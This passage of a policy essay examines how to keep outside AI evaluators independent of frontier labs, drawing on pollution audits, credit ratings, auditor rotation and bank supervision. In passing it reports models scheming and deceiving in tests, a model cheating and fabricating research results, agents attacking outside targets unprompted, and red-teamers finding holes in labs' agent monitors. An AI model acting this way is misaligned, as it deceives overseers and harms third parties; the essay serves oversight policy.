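These ties expose evaluators to capture, but they do not prove that any lab has captured an evaluator. Evaluators have published several findings unfavorable to labs.

In May 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, some of which had appeared after the model's release.

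Anthropic planned to correct the report, and METR reviewed the planned changes too. METR published both reviews and referred readers to the original review, so the correction did not hide the report's initial faults. In March, METR (2026) had similarly published its reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted copy of that report.

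METR also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In two other projects that year, testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside each company. They found new vulnerabilities at both, and METR announced the results.

In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in its own system card and said it had since largely fixed the problem.

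This record makes it hard to argue that METR or Apollo simply tells labs what they want to hear, but it is weaker evidence about how either would behave under real pressure. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in its own system card that GPT-5.6 cheated and fabricated research results, so METR was not revealing something OpenAI had tried to hide. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, and Apollo's warning concerned a version that Anthropic could still change. A harder test would be if an evaluator found a finished model unsafe days before a launch that the lab did not want to delay.

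### What evaluators and labs propose

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms. If every auditor asked for the same conditions, a lab could not choose one that accepted less access or tighter limits on what it could disclose. Labs would get a structured chance to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also call for cooling-off periods and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

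One proposal defines four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how far an auditor had to take the lab's word. The first level matches the best current practice. At the second, the proposal's near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the lab's statements, and examine the lab as a whole. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the lab, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. To protect secrets, a lab could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, or have an AI system summarise it for them.

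The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency, including about conflicts of interest. METR contributed to it, according to its *Careers* page. A small evaluator can cite the shared minimum when a lab offers worse terms, though the standard can't oblige the lab to agree. Evaluators wrote much of both proposals and would gain work if labs adopted them, but they also know first-hand what terms labs offer.

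The labs want to keep more discretion. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it. Developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves developers to judge when and how deeply outsiders should look. The forum gives some fair reasons for caution. Few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, repeating a lab's tests is expensive, and the field lacks technical standards.

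The forum says outsiders can check the lab's own tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the lab lacks. In the last case, the assessor may be working under the lab's direction, and then it would not count as a third party.

The Frontier Model Forum also lists independence of judgement among the marks of a good assessment. But a lab that sets the timing and depth of an assessment can steer even an entirely independent evaluator away from the most likely problems. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

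## Payment models and random assignment of certifiers

The best evidence that auditors become more honest when clients stop choosing and paying them comes from a two-year field experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

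From 1996, the state's High Court required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the board. The court had foreseen the conflict of interest, so audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

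These rules didn't work. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board distrusted the reports so much that it reviewed most of them only as a formality, and an auditor who invented figures was unlikely to be caught.

### What changed for half the plants

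The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor chosen by lottery. A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges also repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.

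In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, measured by the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average stayed at $900.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

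The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't eliminate them. Auditors still reported 39% of plants just below the limit for particulates, while the back-checks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems, nine of them in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely under the new system than under the old one to report that a reading met the standard. This rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. A government may therefore not need to find unusually principled AI certifiers if it can change the terms on which ordinary ones work.

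### Cleaner plants, up to a point

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

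The share of readings that met the standard hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The board's enforcement probably explains this. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity or water, in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits changed a plant's behaviour only if the plant expected the board to act on them. An honest report on an AI lab may likewise change little if no regulator, customer or insurer responds to it.

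The new system had no clear effect on whether plants filed audits. About three in ten plants under each system filed none, although the board could have closed them for it. Assigning an honest auditor doesn't help when a client can skip the audit without being punished.

### Four changes in one package

The experiment can't show which change made the difference, because every plant under the new system got all of them. In the rule for when leniency is profitable, the flat fee removed *F*, the lottery removed *R*, and the back-checks raised *q*. The higher fee may also have raised *V*, since an auditor struck off the list would lose better-paid work.

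Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that some parts would fail alone. If plants still choose their auditors, they will shop for a favourable one even if a central pool pays, and a reputation for leniency will remain valuable even if the colleges repeat some readings. Without any checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or pass it to the plant as a kickback.

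There is some separate evidence on accuracy pay. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as accuracy pay began. The researchers did not randomise the pay change, so something else at the start of the second year could have caused the jump. A government that copied only the pool, or only the lottery, would be relying on economic reasoning rather than the experiment's results.

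Two years is also a short time for people to learn to cheat a new system. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### Adoption in India

Gujarat extended the reform statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the match, and plants pay a fixed amount. 3ie, which supported the study, reports that the revised scheme also included rechecks by academic auditors, that the regulator had taken part from the beginning, and that plants and auditors already agreed the old system was failing. Few industries would be so cooperative. The regulator was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat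 Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

Another Indian state, Odisha, adopted a similar scheme for a middle category of polluting industries. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) picks an auditor at random from its panel and pays them at a rate it sets. The plants pay a standard yearly fee, 25,000 rupees for the larger ones.

India then wrote random assignment into national rules. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires it for registered environment auditors but leaves the fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits assigned by a project's owner but don't explain how these fit with random assignment. The agency that will run the scheme was appointed in March 2026. In June it had not published application forms for auditors, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*.

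Gujarat applied the new system to every eligible plant, which left no plants under the old one for comparison. These later schemes therefore show that governments can run a lottery for auditors, but not that the lottery keeps working.

### The Franken amendment

The US Senate voted 64 to 35 in May 2010 for a similar system for credit ratings. Senator Al Franken's amendment to the bill that became the Dodd–Frank Act would have created an SEC-supervised board with a majority of investors. A bank that wanted a first rating for a mortgage security or other structured product would have had to ask the board to assign a rating agency. The board could have used a lottery, a rotation or a method based partly on past accuracy, but it could not have considered which agency the bank preferred.

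Banks could still have sought favorable ratings by hiring additional agencies of their choice, but investors would always have had one rating from an agency the bank had not picked.

The amendment did not survive negotiations with the House of Representatives. The final law required the SEC to study the problem for two years and then set up an assignment system if it found one necessary or appropriate. Franken's version was the default unless the SEC decided an alternative would serve investors better.

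SEC staff published the study in December 2012. Critics of assignment had argued that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve its methods, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as endorsed by the government. They also worried that the board would send deals to agencies with little experience of that kind of deal. The first objection is strong against a pure lottery. Franken's board could have answered it by giving more work to accurate agencies, but accuracy is difficult to measure when defaults take years to appear. In Gujarat, a college could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can check a bond's chance of default that way, and many of the worst mortgage ratings looked accurate until 2007.

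The staff recommended a public discussion of assignment and its alternatives, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC's main rating reforms, in 2014, left issuers free to choose their agencies. One alternative was already in force as a rule. It lets agencies that the bank has not hired see the same data as those it has, so that they can publish competing ratings. Few did, because nobody was paying them for the work.

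The SEC never showed that assignment would fail. It had discretion not to act, and the large agencies opposed the plan. The market for new subprime securities had also largely disappeared by then, which probably made the problem seem less urgent.

### The choice of certifier and the source of the fee

How a certifier is chosen usually matters more than who pays it, although debates often focus on payment. The table uses the original example, in which the fee is $2 million, future business is worth $10 million and exposure costs $150 million.

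| Arrangement | *F* | *R* | Leniency pays when *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses, and pays only for a pass | $2 million | $10 million | 8% |
| Client chooses, and pays a flat fee | 0 | $10 million | 6.7% |
| Client chooses, and a pool or the state pays a flat fee | 0 | $10 million | 6.7% |
| Regulator assigns, and client pays only for a pass | $2 million | 0 | 1.3% |
| Regulator assigns, and anyone pays a flat fee | 0 | 0 | Never |

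Pooling the fees achieves nothing in this example if the client can still choose another certifier for its next assessment and have the pool pay that certifier instead. The last row assumes that the certifier can't hope for consulting work, free computing or anything else from the client.

**Flat fees from the client** are the easiest reform. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required banks to pay them upfront. This reduced *F*, but a bank could still give its next deal to another agency. The client can also push the fee down until the certifier has to skip tests, as happened in Gujarat, so a regulator would need to set a minimum fee or amount of work. Free-riding is not a serious problem here, because each client pays for its own certificate.

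**Payment by relying parties** removes the client's control over both the fee and future work. But the certifier then wants to please the people who buy its reports, and they may prefer an easy pass, like the life insurers that wanted high private ratings. Free-riding is also worst under this model. Suppose an assessment costs $2 million and is worth $20,000 to each of 500 business customers. Together they would gain $10 million, but no customer would pay for it alone. The certifier could show its findings only to those who paid, but then most of the public would never see them. Business customers would also tend to pay for tests of a model's reliability. They have much less reason to pay for tests of whether it helps strangers make weapons, because most of that harm would fall on other people. An insurer that has to cover the damage has a better reason to pay for those tests.

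**Pooled funding** sets *F* to zero if the pool pays the certifier the same whatever the result, and *R* to zero if the pool also selects the certifier. The plan in Tech Policy Press would do both. Each lab would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. The labs could still influence the fund together, as drug companies do when they negotiate over the FDA's fees.

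Linking contributions to spending would also give the biggest lab more influence. If one lab paid $50 million and five others paid $10 million each, the biggest would supply half the budget, and its threat to leave a voluntary fund would be hard to ignore. A lab could also stay out of the fund and still benefit from the public's greater trust in AI. A compulsory levy would prevent labs from doing either.

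If certifiers are paid from **a public budget**, labs cannot pressure them by withholding fees, but legislators can cut the budget, and officials may want a favourable result for a national champion. Labs would get their assessments free, and foreign governments could use the published results without contributing. This free-riding is tolerable because an assessment costs no more when other countries use it. The larger danger is that each government waits for another to pay.

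**Assignment by a regulator** can be combined with any source of funding. It removes *R* if nothing the client does can affect the certifier's future work, but it gives the certifier a reason to please whoever controls the list. Random selection limits that person's power, and software like Gujarat's limits it further. Certifiers can also do as little as possible, because careful work earns them no extra clients, which is one reason the experiment needed back-checks.

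A lottery also makes it hard for a weak lab to keep getting a lenient certifier. If one certifier in five is lenient, a lab that can choose may use a lenient one every year. With a fresh draw each year, the lab has a 20% chance of getting a lenient one in any given year and a 4% chance of getting one two years in a row.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Fathom propose

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that treats random assignment as an option. Its basic rule would require large developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator regularly, so labs would still choose their own evaluators. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the lab and would publish its own review of the lab's risk report. The framework suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer.

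Anthropic also names the problem of "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to labs at random, "particularly in high-stakes cases". This would answer the objection that a lottery gives certifiers no reason to improve. But a rating based on reasoning would favour evaluators who write persuasively, and a well-argued report can still be wrong. Agencies should therefore also repeat some of the evaluators' tests where they can.

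The pool, the ratings and the lottery are optional measures that governments "could" adopt, while engaging an evaluator is required. If lawmakers adopted only the required parts, the labs would keep most of their current power. One possible safeguard is to let an agency act against a lab whose evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough, or lacked time or access. The government could then challenge a bad choice after the lab had made it.

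OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), also from June, would have large developers "annually retain an independent third party" to audit whether they comply with safety requirements. Developers would still choose their own auditors, and the blueprint has no rule about how the auditors get paid. OpenAI also wants periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified, but the blueprint doesn't specify who would select or pay these organisations.

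OpenAI's third proposal is closer to a public evaluator. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, which would remove *F* and *R* from those evaluations. But CAISI could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the lab could release the model without penalty, so the lab would have little reason to help a slow evaluation finish on time.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls OpenAI's approach the weakest of those it compares, because developers would hire their own auditors instead of using government-licensed evaluators. This criticism is fair for the yearly audit, but it leaves out the certified organisations that would carry out OpenAI's technical assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the more basic objection that the audits and several other parts of the blueprint rely on methods that don't yet exist. Random assignment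 wouldn't solve that problem, because a certifier without a sound test can't give a sound result, however it is chosen.

Fathom favours a market in which the government sets safety outcomes and competing licensed IVOs verify whether AI systems achieve them. Verification would be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. Fathom wants rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence, but its article doesn't specify who should choose or pay the IVO when verification is compulsory.

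Competition can work in the voluntary part if customers reward a strict certificate, as insurance companies did when they paid for S&P's stricter ratings. In the compulsory part, a lab needs only a certificate that satisfies the law. Fathom, the leading campaigner for IVOs, accepts that a competitive market fits the voluntary part "more naturally than the mandatory one". This concession is significant because the compulsory part covers the risks that matter most for frontier models.

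### Drawing lots among a handful of evaluators

Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more firms applied to join than the researchers needed. The firms used the same standard procedures to measure the same pollutants, so it made little difference which one a plant was assigned. Frontier AI has far fewer evaluators, and they are not interchangeable. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, could not simply replace Apollo in a test for deception. A regulator would need a separate list for each kind of risk, and some lists might have only one or two evaluators.

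Even a longer list can shrink quickly. Suppose five evaluators qualify, but one has recently worked for the lab, one lacks the security clearance for a test that uses classified information, and one has no staff free, leaving two in the lottery. The lab could then hire one of the two for an unrelated project, which would disqualify it under the conflict rules and leave only the other. Barring listed evaluators from other significant business with labs, as the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed, would prevent this.

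Assignment is still useful when evaluators are scarce. If only one evaluator can test for a particular risk, a regulator can appoint it. As with the FDA, *R* remains zero as long as the lab can't go elsewhere. The lottery is meant to prevent favouritism by the regulator. Until the list is long enough for a meaningful draw, the regulator could instead publish its reasons for each appointment and let the lab object only on grounds such as a conflict of interest or poor security.

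Guaranteed access is harder to do without. If a lab must accept an assigned evaluator but can decide what the evaluator sees, it can give a lenient evaluator generous access and a strict one only three days with a restricted version of the model. India's national rules authorise auditors on government assignments to enter a site, take samples and obtain relevant documents. An AI law would need to give evaluators an equivalent right to test unreleased models, with enough time and computing power to do it properly. It would also need to set a common minimum security standard for evaluators, so that a lab could not reject one by inventing a requirement that only its preferred evaluator could meet.

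Yearly draws would probably be too frequent. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about the client. A frontier lab's models, internal tools and safeguards are much harder to understand than a chimney. A term of two or three years would still keep *R* at zero if the lab could neither end it early nor influence the next appointment.

No government has yet tried random assignment with AI evaluators, but a small trial is possible. In May 2026, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which IVOs will check whether AI products meet safety outcomes set by the state. The state could let half of the companies choose their IVO, assign IVOs to the rest at random, and have someone repeat a sample of the tests in both groups. Some companies would probably drop out after being assigned a strict IVO. The state should count these departures, which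 would help show how much companies value the freedom to choose.

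## Rotation and limits on job moves

Even if labs still choose their certifiers, a government can limit how long each choice lasts. It can require a lab to switch certifying firms after some years, or let the firm stay but require it to put someone new in charge of the certification. It can also require auditors to wait out a cooling-off period before joining a client or auditing a former employer.

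Only a change of firm reduces *R*, the future business a certifier can lose by being strict. In the base example with a flat fee, *R* is $10 million, or five more years of fees, and leniency is profitable when the chance of exposure is below 6.7%. If the certifier may stay for only two more years, *R* is $4 million and the threshold drops to 2.7%. Under a five-year limit, *R* falls gradually, from $8 million after the first assessment (a threshold of 5.3%) to zero after the fifth. If the chance of exposure is 5%, leniency is profitable only in the first year of the term.

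Rotation rules usually set a maximum stay but no minimum, so a lab could still drop a strict certifier early. A fixed single term would prevent this.

Replacing the person in charge doesn't change *R*, because the firm keeps the client. It can still break up a friendship, and it raises *q*, the chance of exposure, if the successor rereads the file and finds what the predecessor let through.

Limits on job moves address an auditor's hopes of working for the lab, which the rule does not cover. Suppose an auditor could earn $500,000 a year more at the lab for four years, and thinks a harsh report would cut the chance of an offer by ten percentage points. The report would then cost the auditor $200,000 in expected pay, even if it is good for the certifier.

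### Auditors of company accounts

Listed companies must hire an accounting firm to check their accounts, and a partner in the firm leads the work. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud, requires the lead partner to step aside after five years, down from the profession's earlier limit of seven.

*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used the American audit regulator's data and found no decline in audit quality over a partner's five-year term, and little sign that a new partner improved it. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) also found no change in how often accounts contained misstatements. But companies discovered and corrected more past misstatements after a new partner arrived, which suggests that rotation raises *q*.

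*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors in China required more corrections in the departing partner's last year as well as in the successor's first. The departing partner seems to have become stricter, and had good reason to tidy the file because a colleague would soon read it.

Italy has the longest experience with rotating whole audit firms, which it has required of listed companies since 1975. An audit firm served three-year terms and had to leave after nine years, so it could be reappointed after its first two terms but not after its third. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that auditors were more conservative in the third term, as one would expect if *R* matters. Experience could explain part of this, although an auditor has probably learned most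 of what it needs to know about a client by its seventh year.

*Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that new audit firms in Italy worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year and charged 16% less, then more than recovered the discount through higher fees later. Despite the extra hours, the quality of the audited accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than in the years that followed.

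The pattern in American data seems similar. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and no more likely after a long relationship. But most of these companies had changed auditors by choice, and a company with something to hide may look for a new one. The Italian figures are better evidence that auditors do worse work while learning about a new client, because the law forced those changes.

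Studies of Spain and South Korea found no benefit from mandatory rotation. *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?* (Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera, 2009) found that Spanish auditors were no more likely to warn that a struggling company might fail while rotation was law than after its repeal. This was a weak test, because Spain dropped the rule in 1995, before the nine-year limit had forced many audit firms out. South Korea did force firms out after six years, starting in 2006. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) found that fees rose there with no significant change in quality. Korea abandoned the rule and later tried a system in which many listed companies choose their auditor for six years and then take one assigned by the regulator for three.

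A client can also get around rotation. The Italian rule required the dairy company Parmalat to replace Grant Thornton as its main auditor in 1999, and Deloitte took over. But Grant Thornton went on auditing some subsidiaries, including Bonlat in the Cayman Islands, which claimed to hold almost €4 billion in a bank account that did not exist. Parmalat collapsed in 2003. An AI lab could similarly move its riskiest work into a part of the company that the new certifier does not assess.

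In August 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American companies, asked for views on compulsory rotation of audit firms. Audit firms and their clients were overwhelmingly against it. They could cite a 2003 Government Accountability Office study, which estimated that first-year costs could be 43% to 128% higher with a new auditor than with the old one. The study relied on figures from audit firms and companies, though, and most of them opposed rotation. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring rotation. The Senate never took up the bill, but the board had dropped the idea by early 2014.

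Since June 2016, EU Regulation 537/2014 has limited an audit firm to ten years with a bank, insurer or listed company, followed by at least four years away. Member states may allow 20 years if the company puts the work out to tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. A ten-year limit has little effect for most of the term. If a certifier looks five years ahead, as in the base example, *R* doesn't begin to fall from $10 million until the fifth year.

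### Inspectors who come back

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply global brands. Inspectors checked for problems such as child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. They reported fewer violations when a member of the team had inspected the factory before, and also when the factory, not the buyer, paid for the inspection.

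Factories may improve between visits, so the paper uses statistical controls to try to compare returning and new inspectors at factories with similar histories. The result suggests that familiarity with a client can soften an individual inspector's judgement even if the inspection firm's incentives stay the same, which is the problem personnel rotation is supposed to solve.

EU rules for other certifiers rely more on rotating people than on rotating firms. A lead analyst at a credit rating agency may work on the same issuer for four years, other analysts for five, and those who approve ratings for seven. Each must then stop working on that issuer for two years. Small agencies can apply for an exemption. Issuers have to change agencies only for re-securitisations, which are securities built from other securities, such as the CDOs of 2007. Banks have issued few of these since the financial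 crisis, so regulators have learned little from the rule. For medical devices, a notified body's lead auditor may not lead or attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, but the manufacturer can keep the same notified body indefinitely.

Gujarat's old pollution audits show that rotating auditors is not enough to prevent capture if clients still choose them. An auditor could work for the same plant for only three years, but the plant could then hire another lenient auditor, and the first could find other plants to audit.

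### Auditors who join their clients

The clearest evidence on job moves comes from credit ratings. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examines analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated. Before the move, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to other agencies' ratings of the same companies. They did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so general leniency or lack of skill does not explain the result.

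American patent examiners seem to behave the same way. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them and that the extra patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

The evidence about the FDA is weaker. Bien and Prasad (2016), in *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers*, traced 55 people who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. Bien and Prasad did not test whether these reviewers had been lenient, and specialists in cancer drugs have few other places to work.

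The prospect of a job can also make people stricter, because some employers want to hire whoever is best at finding faults. In *The Job Rating Game* (2020), Kempf found that Moody's analysts who rated securitised debt more accurately were more likely to move to an investment bank. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers and found that those who later joined law firms defending clients against the SEC had generally won tougher outcomes while at the agency.

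Both sets of findings can be right, because employers may reward both skill and leniency towards themselves. An SEC lawyer can impress a law firm by being hard on a company with no ties to the firm. An AI evaluator can't do this so easily, because the half-dozen labs that pay best are also the ones they assess. A lab might still hire a rigorous evaluator, since it needs people who can find faults in its models. But it would presumably prefer one who reports the faults in private and words the public report gently.

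### Evaluators who work inside the lab

Familiarity has become a more pressing issue since labs began letting evaluators in. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed embedded evaluators as one of five elements of possible legislation.

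There is a good case for this. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had, without being asked, attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but it is right that an evaluator who arrives shortly before release learns little about how the lab used the model in the preceding months.

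Anthropic has since given six METR employees workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact some of what they write, and soon used it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Few outsiders can therefore judge whether the embedded team was too lenient. A new team leader with access to the unredacted file could judge this, which is a strong reason to rotate the leader.

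Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, and American regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. GAO has warned that banks can exploit the relationships that form there, according to FinTech Futures' *GAO urges FDIC to stop examiners fishing for bank jobs*. Banks may also promise to hire an examiner's former colleagues, or to buy services from a business where the examiner used to work. A cooling-off period that applied only to the examiner would not prevent either kind of promise.

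The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency require their lead supervisors at large banks to change assignments after about five years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has no such rule for its case managers, who help decide what happens to examiners' findings. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) recommended that the FDIC consider one. The FDIC disagreed, saying that case managers are a defence against capture because they are separate from the examiners. GAO answered that case managers can be captured too. Examiners at two banks had complained that managers changed their conclusions without consulting them or didn't welcome other views. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that GAO was still pressing the FDIC in June 2026. This suggests that AI certifiers should rotate the people who approve the final report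 as well as those who work in the lab.

GAO identified a risk but did not measure its effects, so the bank evidence can't show how much rotation helps. Rotation doesn't guarantee that supervisors will act on the problems they find. The Federal Reserve had a rotation rule and found numerous weaknesses in the management of Silicon Valley Bank, but GAO reports that it did not pursue enforcement until the bank was close to collapse in March 2023. Rotating staff every five years may also be too slow. When David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision in 2009, one person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks. This is a single anecdote, but people do form friendships in less than five years.

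Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the bank comparison fails altogether, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Rotation would do little about this if the replacement came from the same social circle.

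Accenture, a large consulting company, would bring in people from outside that circle. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and an evaluator that has invested so much alongside one lab would find it expensive to fall out with that lab. Limiting the firm to a short term as evaluator would reduce this dependence but make such investments less attractive.

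### The cost in scarce experts

Compulsory changes of firm would probably lose the most expertise. Suppose a new certifier finds 60% of a lab's serious faults in its first year and 80% in each later year. With three-year terms it finds 73% on average, and with nine-year terms 78%. If the weak period lasts three years, as it did in Italy, a certifier with a three-year term would be replaced before it improved. A certifier has to learn how the lab trains models, who approves releases and which internal tools record incidents. This knowledge lasts longer than knowledge of a particular model, which goes out of date within months as labs replace their models, whether or not the certifier changes.

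Firm rotation also requires enough qualified certifiers. If only two can test for biological risks, they would exchange clients every few years. This would usefully remove the lab's power to choose, but each certifier would know that the other will soon read its old files, and both might prefer not to examine the other's work too closely. Until there are more certifiers, a limit of about six years, with a full handover of files, is probably the most a regulator should require.

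Changing the lead evaluator every two or three years is much less disruptive, since the rest of the team stays and the old leader can move to another lab's assessment. The American evidence suggests the benefit may also be small. Rotation is still worthwhile in AI because redactions leave so few people able to reread the work. A certifier with only one specialist in a subject can't rotate that person, but it could ask an outside specialist to review the file.

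A ban on evaluators joining a lab they have just assessed transfers best to AI certification, because it addresses the bias with the most direct evidence and takes nobody away from work in progress. It would make recruitment harder, since some people will not join a certifier if they can't leave for a lab. To limit this effect, the ban could last one year and cover only the labs that the person assessed in the year before leaving. The certifier could also pay people during the ban. If three senior evaluators earning $400,000 each leave every year, this would cost $1.2 million, a tenth of the income of the certifier with $12 million in yearly fees.

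A certifier in California probably couldn't impose such a wait by contract, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from taking a job. The legislature would have to impose one, and it removed a 12-month wait from AB 1405. Sarbanes-Oxley instead bars an audit firm from auditing a company whose new finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. A similar rule would be dangerous in a field with few certifiers, since a lab could get rid of a strict one by hiring from it. A rule for AI certifiers should therefore penalise the lab for the hire and leave the certifier in place.

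People also move from labs to evaluators, and strict limits on these moves would exclude many of the most knowledgeable people. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that AI companies and safety officials consider former lab staff well suited to the work. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent lab employee could work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task but could not lead it. Because the lead auditor could be a figurehead for the subcontractor, they also suggest that leads sign their findings.

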